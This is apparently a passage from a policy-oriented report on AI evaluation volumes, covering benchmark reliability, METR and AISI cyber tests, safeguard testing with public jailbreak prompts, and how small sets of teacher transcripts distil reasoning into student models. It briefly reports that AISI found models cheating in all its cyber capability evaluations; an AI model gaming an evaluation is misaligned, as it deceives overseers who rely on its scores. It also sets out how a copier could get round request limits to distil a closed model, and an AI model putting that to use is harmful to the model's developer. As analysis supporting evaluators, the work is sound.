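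Evaluators have good reason to keep their agentic transcripts, because without them nobody can tell whether a failure comes from a weak model or a broken test. Kapoor and colleagues published theirs, so anyone can download those attempts by GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 and train on them without prompting either model.

### Which errors more tasks reduce

Whether paying for more tasks helps an evaluator depends on the claim it wants to make. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found this in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* when they reanalysed 29,923 attempts from the leaderboard. By then the leaderboard covered 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model.

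They used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing that divides the variation in results into parts due to the models, the tasks, the scaffolds and their combinations. For one benchmark, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$R=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

where *n*ᵢ is the number of tasks and *n*ₐ the number of scaffolds. The term σ²_M is the variance due to differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds. Some models do unusually well on particular tasks, which σ²_IM measures, and some do unusually well with particular scaffolds, which σ²_MA measures. The last term, σ²_e, covers the remaining variation. A reliability near 1 means that a fresh choice of tasks and scaffolds would give much the same ranking, and a reliability near 0 means that the ranking mostly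 reflects the choices the evaluator happened to make.

Adding tasks reduces every error term that has *n*ᵢ beneath it. It does nothing to σ²_MA/*n*ₐ, so even with infinitely many tasks the reliability cannot exceed

$$R_{\max}=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

Online Mind2Web has a reliability of 0.148 with its 300 tasks, and unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.153. At that ceiling, the error from the choice of scaffold is about five and a half times as large as the lasting differences between models. Across all nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

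The same attempts are much better evidence about complete agents than about the underlying models. The reliability of rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold is between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. A company choosing an agent to buy can rely on the first range, but a government is probably more interested in the model, because whoever misuses it can build a different scaffold.

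Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, rather than using just one, also raises the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. They checked their adjusted ranking against four benchmarks left out of the analysis. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the leaderboard's scores. This is encouraging, but each check involved only 6 to 20 models.

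The estimates of scaffold error are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For Online Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The exact ceilings are therefore not very reliable, but it still follows from the algebra that adding tasks cannot average out the error from using too few scaffolds.

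Absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. An unusually hard task set lowers every model's score without changing their order. This is harmless for a leaderboard, but it could lead a government that has set a danger threshold at, say, 50% to misjudge whether a model has crossed it.

### Testing an unfamiliar model

With about 6,000 attempts, an evaluator can place an unfamiliar model among known ones and identify its broad strengths. The variety of tests gives some protection against a developer that has trained its model for one benchmark, and private tasks give more. The index includes AutomationBench-AA, which uses 657 held-out tasks, and FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists as private.

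However, the resulting position reflects the model's performance in the scaffolds that Artificial Analysis chose. Using the same set-up for every model makes the comparison fair, but it may underrate a model whose developer designed it for different tools. An evaluator could check for this by repeating the 1,552 agentic attempts in two more scaffolds. This would add 3,104 attempts, for a total of 9,356, and triple the number of agentic transcripts. Based on Hardy and colleagues' figures, it would probably strengthen a claim about the underlying model more than adding the same number of new tasks would.

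General suites are much less useful for judging how dangerous a model is. The index includes some security work within Terminal-Bench, but Kapoor and colleagues list cybersecurity among the fields their leaderboard leaves out. A high score is a good reason to test a model for dangerous abilities, but a mediocre score doesn't justify skipping those tests, because the model may be better at hacking than at office work or physics. GLM-5.2 may be an example, since in CAISI's results the American model it matched in hacking was newer than the one it matched overall.

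## Tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards

A government worried that a model could break into computer networks will want to test it on a job of realistic length. Such jobs are hard to build and take a model a long time, so the tests tend to have few tasks and very long transcripts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at a simulated network attack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The 350 short attempts could use up to 875 million tokens per model, and the ten long ones up to a billion. Output is only a small part of these totals.

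Several models in that comparison were closed and American, so AISI is itself a foreign evaluator of closed models, though it is from an allied country and tests them by agreement.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that studies how well AI systems work on their own, scores models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

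METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 attempts per model. (Six attempts at all 228 tasks would make 1,368. METR keeps a small separate set of tasks for preparing the agent, which may explain part of the difference.)

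Even 1,000 attempts give only a rough estimate. In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. It later corrected an error that had affected its measurements, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test suite has too few tasks that the newest models fail.

More attempts at the same tasks would not help much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the mixed tasks are coin flips. With *m* tasks and *k* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is then

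$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{12k}\right)$$

The 1/6 comes from differences between tasks, so more attempts per task don't reduce it. The 1/(12*k*) comes from chance variation between attempts at the same task. Six attempts at each of 100 tasks therefore give about the same precision as one attempt at each of 138 tasks, but produce 600 transcripts instead of 138.

AISI has also begun to run out of hard tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its narrow hacking suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and that Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Harder tasks will mean longer transcripts. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's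 work and billions for work that takes weeks.

### Ten attempts at a network attack

The simulated attack is The Last Ones, the 32-step test that AISI and CAISI also gave to Kimi K3. The model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and tries to take over all of it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts.

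As with Kimi K3, a single genuine success is enough to show that the model can do the task. But AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and METR flags suspicious attempts and has several people review them before it finalizes the scores. The need to check for cheating is another reason to keep transcripts.

Ten attempts say much less about how often the model succeeds. For three successes in ten, the exact 95% confidence interval runs between the two success rates *p*_L and *p*_U that satisfy

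$$P(X\ge 3\mid p_L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le 3\mid p_U)=0.025$$

where *X* is the number of successes in ten independent attempts. The solutions are about 7% and 65%. Six successes in ten give an interval from 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a difference at least this large would still arise about 37% of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from Cooling Tower, a second simulated network. The earlier version never completed it, and the newer one did so in three attempts out of ten.

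Measuring a 30% success rate to within five percentage points would take about 320 attempts and up to 32 billion tokens. AISI priced a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 320 such attempts would cost around $27,000.

A government may not need the extra precision, because an attacker can keep trying. At $85 an attempt, one success costs about $1,300 on average if the true rate is 7%, and about $130 if it is 65%. Both are cheap for control of a company's network. But real attackers would face obstacles missing from the simulation, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

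### Why absence costs more to show

A model with a true success rate of 10% would still fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

The 3/*n* rule given earlier for rare misbehaviour applies here too, so a bound of once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. If the model succeeds once, the 3 becomes 4.7, and the same bound takes about 4,700 attempts. (With only ten attempts the approximation is poor, and the exact upper bound is 26%.)

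This gets expensive for long tasks. At the Opus price, 3,000 attempts at The Last Ones would cost about $255,000 and use up to 300 billion tokens. The earlier guess for Kimi K3's attempts was that 2% of tokens were output. At that share, the 3,000 attempts would produce up to six billion output tokens, about 20 times the upper limit estimated for CAISI's GLM-5.2 scores.

The bound has to be lower if the government is worried about states than if it is worried about criminals. The AI security company Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $85 an attempt, ten failures show that a success costs at least about $330 on average, which would hardly deter a criminal. Three thousand failures raise that minimum to $85,000, which would deter many criminals but probably not a state.

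Even then, the bound applies only to one simulated network, with one set of tools and one token budget. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks show that a model can fail one task every time and solve another of similar length every time. Spreading the attempts over many networks would give better evidence, but would require building more networks.

An evaluator also needs permission to send that many requests. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits can keep evaluators who have only the commercial product from getting statistically significant results. Even invited testers can have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

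### How elicitation multiplies the volume

A model may fail a task because it ran out of tokens. AISI reports that no model it tested completed The Last Ones with a token budget below 30 million, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that none of them could. Since longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones a government cares about most.

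AISI and Irregular tested the effect of larger token budgets on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and that they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

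Retries also add to the archive. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers within a single attempt. They gave six models 398 tasks from five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made five attempts at every task with no feedback and five more in which it learned whether each answer was correct. Each model therefore made 3,980 attempts, ten times as many as one attempt per task would have required.

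Allowing further answers raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, the gain was 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Testing with feedback is realistic for hacking, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

The benefit of a larger token limit varied greatly by subject. Raising the limit on a software-repair benchmark from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues drew on AISI's earlier hacking results for ten models, all of which were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Evaluators can therefore stop early in some fields without losing much, but this doesn't seem to be true of hacking.

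An evaluator may also try different prompts and scaffolds. The most tokens that a test can use is then

$$\text{tokens}=\text{tasks}\times\text{attempts per task}\times\text{variants}\times\text{budget per attempt}$$

The hacking set in that study had 71 tasks with five attempts at each. Testing one variant with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt would use at most about 0.9 billion tokens. Testing three variants with a budget of 50 million would use at most 53 billion, or 60 times as many. Actual use would be lower, because an attempt ends when the model succeeds. In the tests with Irregular, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and just under $60 for the most expensive, so most attempts probably stopped well short of the limit.

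METR compares scaffolds on its small development set, then uses only one of them for the main test. This avoids most of the extra transcripts that testing every variant would require, but the chosen scaffold may suit the development tasks better than those in the main test.

### Counting safeguard tests

Safeguard tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests and how easily a user can get around the refusal. CAISI ran these tests on the public versions of American models, with the safeguards on. A foreign evaluator could run the same tests through an ordinary customer account, unless the company noticed and closed the account.

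CAISI's cyber set has 30 malicious requests, each needing one reply. CAISI measured how often each model complied with the plain requests, and how often it complied when they were combined with the most effective of 30 public attack prompts for that model. If CAISI tried every prompt on every request, each model gave 30 + 30 × 30 = 930 replies. At a guess of 500 tokens per reply, that is 465,000 output tokens, fewer than a single long hacking attempt could produce.

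The prompt that does best in a test tends to look better than it is, because some of its success is luck. Suppose that each of the 30 prompts really works on 5% of requests, independently of the others. If each is tried on 30 requests, the best one will work at least four times, an apparent success rate of 13% or more, in about 85% of such tests. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt on one set of requests and measuring it on another, which adds little text. CAISI did this when it chose among 31 public attacks in a related test of whether outsiders could hijack an agent.

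Thirty requests are also too few to show that a safeguard is reliable. If a model refused all 30, its true rate of compliance with similar requests could still be nearly 10%. Lowering this upper bound to 0.1% would again take about 3,000 requests, but at 500 tokens per reply, that is only 1.5 million output tokens.

CAISI's other, longer cyber safeguard test gave models ten exploit-writing tasks of up to 300 turns each and recorded when they began to refuse. GLM-5.2 never refused, so it could have produced up to 3,000 replies that helped write exploits, whereas a model with strong safeguards would produce mostly refusals.

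### The transcripts a copier would want most

The most useful outputs to someone copying the model would be transcripts of successful attempts at dangerous tasks, such as a completed network attack. An ordinary customer would struggle to collect these because the public product's safeguards are meant to block such requests. The evaluator already has them, separated from the failed attempts.

AISI's published results for Mythos Preview include 12 completed network attacks, nine on The Last Ones and three on Cooling Tower. In April, AISI also reported a 73% success rate on shorter, expert-level hacking tasks. If the model made five attempts at each of the eight expert tasks in the 70-task suite, about 29 of the 40 transcripts end in success. Failed attempts also have some value, because an attempt that stalls after step 22 of The Last Ones still records how the model completed the first 22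 steps.

The number of successful transcripts an evaluation produces depends on how capable the model is. An evaluator trying to show that a weak model is harmless may collect thousands of transcripts, nearly all of them failures. With a model as strong as Mythos Preview, ten attempts are enough to show that it is dangerous and to record several complete attacks.

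## Distillation with about a thousand examples

About a thousand examples can be enough to change a student model a great deal if it is already strong. In the best-known demonstration, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, taught an ordinary language model to reason at length with 1,000 examples and 26 minutes of training on 16 processors. A dangerous-capability test may yield far fewer successful transcripts, only a few dozen.

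### How s1 cut 59,000 questions to 1,000

The team gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, about half of them mathematics problems from a single collection. They sent each question once to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model whose traces they could read. They stored each trace and answer, then filtered the results.

1. **Quality.** Dropping questions with failed requests left 54,116, and dropping badly formatted ones left 51,581. The team picked 384 examples at this point from sources they trusted.
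2. **Difficulty.** Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7 and 32 billion weights, tried the questions. The team threw out every question that either of them solved, which left 24,496.
3. **Diversity.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions into about 50 subjects. To fill the remaining places, the team repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it. The question with the longest trace had about half the chance of selection, the next longest a quarter, and so on.

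Wrong answers stayed in the dataset, and only 53.6% of the final 1,000 were correct when checked later. The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was the larger of the two models used in the difficulty filter, so the filter had removed the questions the student could already solve.

| | AIME 2024, % | MATH500, % | GPQA-Diamond, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
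| With "budget forcing" as well | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Teacher | 60.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

Budget forcing uses nothing from the teacher. When the student is about to end its reasoning, a program blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait". The student then often checks its work and corrects a mistake.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% means seven more correct answers. The 8.6-point gain on MATH500, which has 500 problems, is better evidence, at more than four standard errors. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent. GPQA was also partly familiar to the student, because the pool included 348 other GPQA questions and the selection rule favoured those that Gemini had answered correctly.

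### Random selection and the full set

To test whether the filtering mattered, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same student on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the pool. It scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% for the filtered set under the same test conditions. On MATH500, the scores were 90.6% for the random set and 93.0% for the filtered set. Training on random examples was enough to produce almost three quarters of the improvement on MATH500, while careful selection seems to have helped mostly with the hardest problems. Selecting for diversity alone gave the lowest AIME score, 26.7%, which was no better than the student's score before training.

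Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 processor-hours instead of seven and gave 53.3% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that the full set offered no substantial gain. But their 95% interval for the difference on AIME runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the test could have missed a large benefit. The interval on MATH500 is much narrower, about two and a half points either way.

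The choice of teacher mattered more. A week after releasing s1, the team kept the same 1,000 questions but replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's. The student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The team also tried Claude 3.7 as the teacher and got worse results than with R1, but didn't publish the scores.

The student learned less from incomplete examples. Capping training examples at 4,096 tokens cut off the endings of 74% of them. The student then scored 30% on AIME 2024 instead of 50% and wrote about three times as much reasoning, apparently because few of its training traces reached an answer. Evaluation transcripts that stop at a token limit may have the same defect.

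### LIMO

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared less than a week after s1, describes training the same student on 817 examples. It reports that the student's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500. The untrained student's AIME score is ten points lower than in s1. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues made one, so the gains in the two papers are not directly comparable.

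The result doesn't seem to come from memorised test problems. Muennighoff and colleagues list a score of 44.6% for LIMO on AIME 2025, a contest held after the student model was released.

Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small Qwen model could solve in a few attempts. They then ran R1 and other strong reasoning models on the rest repeatedly, and kept only the problems on which these models had low success rates. They collected solutions from several sources, including R1, weaker models and human experts. From the solutions with correct answers, they selected for clear structure and frequent checking.

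Two smaller experiments tested these choices. In the first, the team sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades of quality and trained a separate student on each grade. The student trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than the one trained on the worst. In the second, they compared 500 easy problems with 500 problems from past AIME contests, all with solutions by R1. The student trained on the AIME problems scored 16 points higher on AIME 2024 and reached 51.5%, close to the full LIMO result. The AIME problems were chosen at random from a public contest's archive, so the team got much of LIMO's gain without its enormous search.

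### Drawing out what the student already knows

Both teams explain their results the same way. The student model has already learned a lot of mathematics from the trillions of tokens in pretraining, its first and by far its largest stage of training, but it tends to answer too quickly. Training on the examples teaches it to use that mathematics by working through a problem at length, checking steps and trying another approach when one fails.

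This idea predates reasoning models. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-weight model from Meta to act as a helpful assistant with 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 of these examples from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. None of the answers came from a stronger model. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

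From this, Zhou and colleagues hypothesized that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. In a separate test with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many examples didn't improve its answers. However, LIMA was less robust than commercial assistants, and human preference is a weaker test of ability than a mathematics contest.

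The explanation is plausible given how training works. The 1,000 s1 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, less than 1/200,000 of a trillion, and the student went through them five times. A habit that appears in every example, such as checking a result before answering, is reinforced about 5,000 times, while a theorem that appears in one example is reinforced only five times. Such a set can probably change a habit but can't teach much of a new subject.

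If the explanation is right, and the student learns mainly from how the examples proceed, the examples should not have to be correct or cover the subject of the test. The s1 results fit the first prediction, as nearly half of the training answers were wrong. Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Warm Up Before You Train*, tested the second with logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. They collected long solutions from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and kept the wrong ones. After training on 4,500 of these solutions, a student with 3 billion weights improved from 43.8% to 54.0% on the MATH500 problems, although the puzzles contain no mathematics beyond simple logic.

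Short solutions to the same kind of puzzle instead lowered the student's mathematics score to 11%. Those solutions came from a different model, one that doesn't reason at length, so the change of model may account for some of the difference. Still, the result strongly suggests that the long reasoning was what helped.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) provide indirect evidence from the reverse case in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*. They trained four small reasoning models on ordinary chemistry answers without traces. The models soon wrote far fewer complete traces, but in several settings their accuracy remained high when they did write one. Models can apparently stop reasoning at length while keeping much of the underlying ability.

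### Weaker students

The same examples should help a model less if it learned less in pretraining. Ye and colleagues tested this by training Qwen1.5-32B, an older model with the same size and design as Qwen2.5-32B, on the LIMO set. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and about 60% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for Qwen2.5-32B. The two models differ mainly in their pretraining data, which was better for Qwen2.5, particularly in mathematics and code. This is the best single piece of evidence for the explanation, although it compares the models' final scores rather than their improvement from training.

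Shrestha and colleagues found a similar pattern with their puzzles. In mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 22 points, Llama-3.1-8B gained 13, Llama-3.2-3B gained less than two, and Olmo2-1B gained less than one.

Most of the impressive results come from Qwen models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the second version of s1 as covering several sizes, all Qwen. Shrestha and colleagues tested other families partly because earlier work had questioned whether patterns seen in Qwen models apply more widely. A thousand good examples evidently don't work on every capable student, even among Qwen models. When Shrestha and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on the s1 examples, its score on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, fell from 64% to 24%. With training settings closer to the original ones, it still reached only 31%. They couldn't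 explain the damage, but part of the reason may be that this model, unlike the one in s1, had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

### Other subjects, and more examples

Shrestha and colleagues also trained their 3-billion-weight student on only 1,000 puzzle solutions, to match the size of the s1 set.

| Training set | MATH500, % | HumanEval+, % | MMLU-Pro, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 32.5 | 29.2 |
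| 1,000 puzzle solutions | 51.8 | 35.1 | 32.9 |
| 4,500 puzzle solutions | 54.0 | 47.8 | 38.2 |
| 1,000 s1 examples | 53.9 | 39.5 | 28.1 |

Training on 1,000 puzzle solutions gave the student nearly 80% of the gain in mathematics that it got from 4,500, but only about 17% of the gain in programming and about 40% of the gain on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects. Shrestha and colleagues call the results with 1,000 "slightly lower", which is true of mathematics but not of programming. Part of the difference between 1,000 and 4,500 may come from shorter training, because three passes through a smaller set adjust the weights fewer times.

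Long reasoning helped little with factual recall. After training on 4,500 puzzle solutions, the student's score on the physics questions in MMLU-Pro rose from 24% to 34%. Its history score rose from 25% to 30%, which is within the variation between repeated runs. This fits the explanation too, since a model that never learned the population of an ancient city can't work it out by reasoning.

Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, challenge the idea that a small, carefully chosen set is enough. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 R1 solutions drawn at random from a broad collection. The random set did about as well as the s1 questions with R1's traces, and better than LIMO. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the student scored 29.0% before training, 34.0% with LIMO, 36.9% with s1 and 37.1% with the random set. In s1's own experiments, random selection did clearly worse on AIME, but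 those experiments used a much stronger student, a different pool of questions and a harder mathematics test.

Most of the student's scores also kept rising as Li and colleagues added examples. The first 1,000 examples produced between 38% and 63% of the improvement that the student got from all 500,000, depending on the test.

A stronger student still benefits from more examples in some subjects. When Li and colleagues went from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the 8-billion-weight student gained 9.7 points on MATH500, while one with 70 billion weights gained 2.2, perhaps because it was already at 86%. On SuperGPQA, a test covering 285 graduate subjects, the larger student gained 4.6 points and the smaller one 3.9. Covering many subjects seems to take many more examples than teaching a habit of careful reasoning, even when the student already knows a lot.

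### Examples kept and outputs collected

A limit on requests restricts the outputs a copier can collect, which may be far more than the examples it trains on.

| Training set | Examples kept | Outputs requested from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| s1, first version | 1,000 | 59,029, from Gemini |
| s1, second version | 1,000 | About 1,000, from R1 |
| LIMO | 817 | Not reported |
| LIMO's test with past AIME problems | 500 | At least 500, from R1 |
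| NaturalThoughts, random set | 1,000 | About 1,000, from R1, if collected alone |
| Logic puzzles | 1,000 or 4,500 | About as many as were kept, from QwQ-32B |
| LIMA | 1,000 | None |

For the first version of s1, Gemini generated an average of 3,600 reasoning tokens per question, or about 210 million in total. The team trained on about 2% of those tokens. They also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the two Qwen models' answers, which would have taken about 100,000 further requests if both models tried every question in the pool. They didn't train the student on the grades.

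LIMO probably required many more than 817 model outputs. Even R1 usually failed on its problems, so each correct solution could take many attempts. At a 10% success rate, for example, 817 correct solutions would take about 8,000 attempts, not counting attempts on problems that the team later discarded.

The second version of s1 is the more worrying precedent for a company that wants to limit copying. The team had already chosen its questions with the help of Gemini, so it needed only about 1,000 outputs from R1. A copier could likewise use open models to find hard and varied questions, then send only the final 1,000 to the closed model it wants to copy. A limit of 5,000 requests would have prevented the first version of s1 but not the second. If the copier wanted 1,000 correct answers and the teacher got 63% of the questions right, as R1 did on these, it would need about 1,600 requests.

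A company can make distillation harder by hiding the reasoning traces, which all the reasoning experiments in the table relied on. That may not be enough, because a student can also improve by training on final answers alone. In a test with 10,000 examples, Li and colleagues removed R1's traces and trained the student only on the short solutions that followed them. The student scored up to 34.0% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 29.0% before training and 37.6% when the traces were included.

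### How much of the teacher these students copied

The students learned the teacher's manner of reasoning. R1 and QwQ-32B, both with published weights, taught it well, so a copier doesn't need a leading closed model for this. A copier can then improve the student further without any more teacher outputs. Shrestha and colleagues took the student trained on puzzles and rewarded it for correct answers to just 100 mathematics problems, which raised its score on MATH500 to 64.5%. The same model without the puzzle training reached 63.2% after practising on 7,500 problems.

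The results also meet the second definition of copying, a marked gain in one domain, but only where the student already had most of the knowledge. After training, s1 came within one problem of its teacher on AIME 2024. Qwen1.5's failure in mathematics shows that a similar result is unlikely in a field that the student's pretraining barely covered.

These experiments don't come close to a broad match with the teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues compared s1 with Gemini only on those 30 contest problems, and in the broader tests by Li and colleagues, small training sets fell well short of large ones.

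The experiments are also less relevant to today's strongest developers than they would have been in early 2025, when few open models reasoned at length. A company like Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 solves nearly every problem in CAISI's mathematics sets, would gain little from another thousand mathematics traces. It might gain more from transcripts of successful network attacks if its model already knew the techniques but used them badly. None of these experiments trained a student on long agentic transcripts, so they don't show how many of those a student would need.

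## Distillation with tens of thousands to millions of examples

Before reasoning models, large distillation sets mostly contained finished answers. In March 2023, a Stanford team released Alpaca, a Meta model with 7 billion weights that they had trained on 52,000 instructions and answers. They generated these examples with an OpenAI model for less than $500. Zhou and colleagues later used the same examples to train the larger model that LIMA outperformed. Within weeks of Alpaca's release, another team trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing website, so the team didn't need to send ChatGPT any prompts to build the training set. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they estimated that Vicuna reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

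*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models had gained any ability. The team trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge and coding, more imitation data brought little improvement and sometimes lowered scores, while a larger starting model helped a good deal. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy. Imitation worked much better when it was narrow. The team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers resembling one test of factual knowledge, and a model trained on them closed much of the gap with ChatGPT on that test.

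Less than two weeks later, Microsoft researchers described Orca, a 13-billion-weight model trained on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. They had prompted both teachers to explain their answers step by step. Orca matched ChatGPT on a collection of hard reasoning tasks but trailed GPT-4. Orca used both explanations and far more examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

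Training on reasoning traces has since weakened the first half of the critique. A student that copies the style of a trace learns a way of working through problems, and its test scores rise along with its ratings. The second half, that a student's pretraining limits what imitation can achieve, has held up better.

### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model and six smaller student models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. It trained the students on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems and the rest covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company used rejection sampling, generating candidate answers and keeping only the good ones, for R1's own fine-tuning. The 800,000 examples therefore took more than 800,000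 outputs to produce, perhaps several times more.

The table compares three of the students with their teacher, R1. The students' scores come from Li and colleagues, and R1's come from *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025).

| Model | Weights | MATH500, % | GPQA-Diamond, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 89.1 | 46.3 |
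| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 billion | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Meta's chat version of the 8-billion-weight Llama scores 49.1% on MATH500, a mathematics test, and 29.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The distilled model closed 83% of the gap between that version and R1 on MATH500 but only 41% on GPQA-Diamond.

The smaller Qwen student gained even less outside mathematics. It scored 56.8% on MMLU-Pro and 29.8% on SuperGPQA, the two broad tests of academic subjects, compared with 56.5% and 29.5% for the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen that specialised in mathematics. Still, the scores suggest that distillation transferred little of R1's general knowledge to this student.

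### Scores against set size

DeepSeek kept its 800,000 examples private, so outsiders built their own sets. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), one of the larger public efforts, is a series of increasingly large training sets in mathematics, code and science. On AIME 2025, the team's 7-billion-weight students scored 12.7% with 17,000 examples, 25.3% with 114,000, 38.7% with one million and 53.3% with 1.2 million. The team also changed its method each time, so these scores don't isolate the effect of size. The last set was only about a fifth larger than the one before, but its student scored 14.6 points higher, so most of that gain must have come from the method.

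Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after training on 10,000, 100,000 and 1.2 million examples from OpenThoughts3, the last set in the series. They did the same with random selections from their own collection, NaturalThoughts.

| Training set | Examples | MATH500, % | GPQA-Diamond, % | MMLU-Pro, % | SuperGPQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
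| None | 0 | 69.7 | 34.1 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 10,000 | 83.2 | 34.7 | 59.1 | 28.5 |
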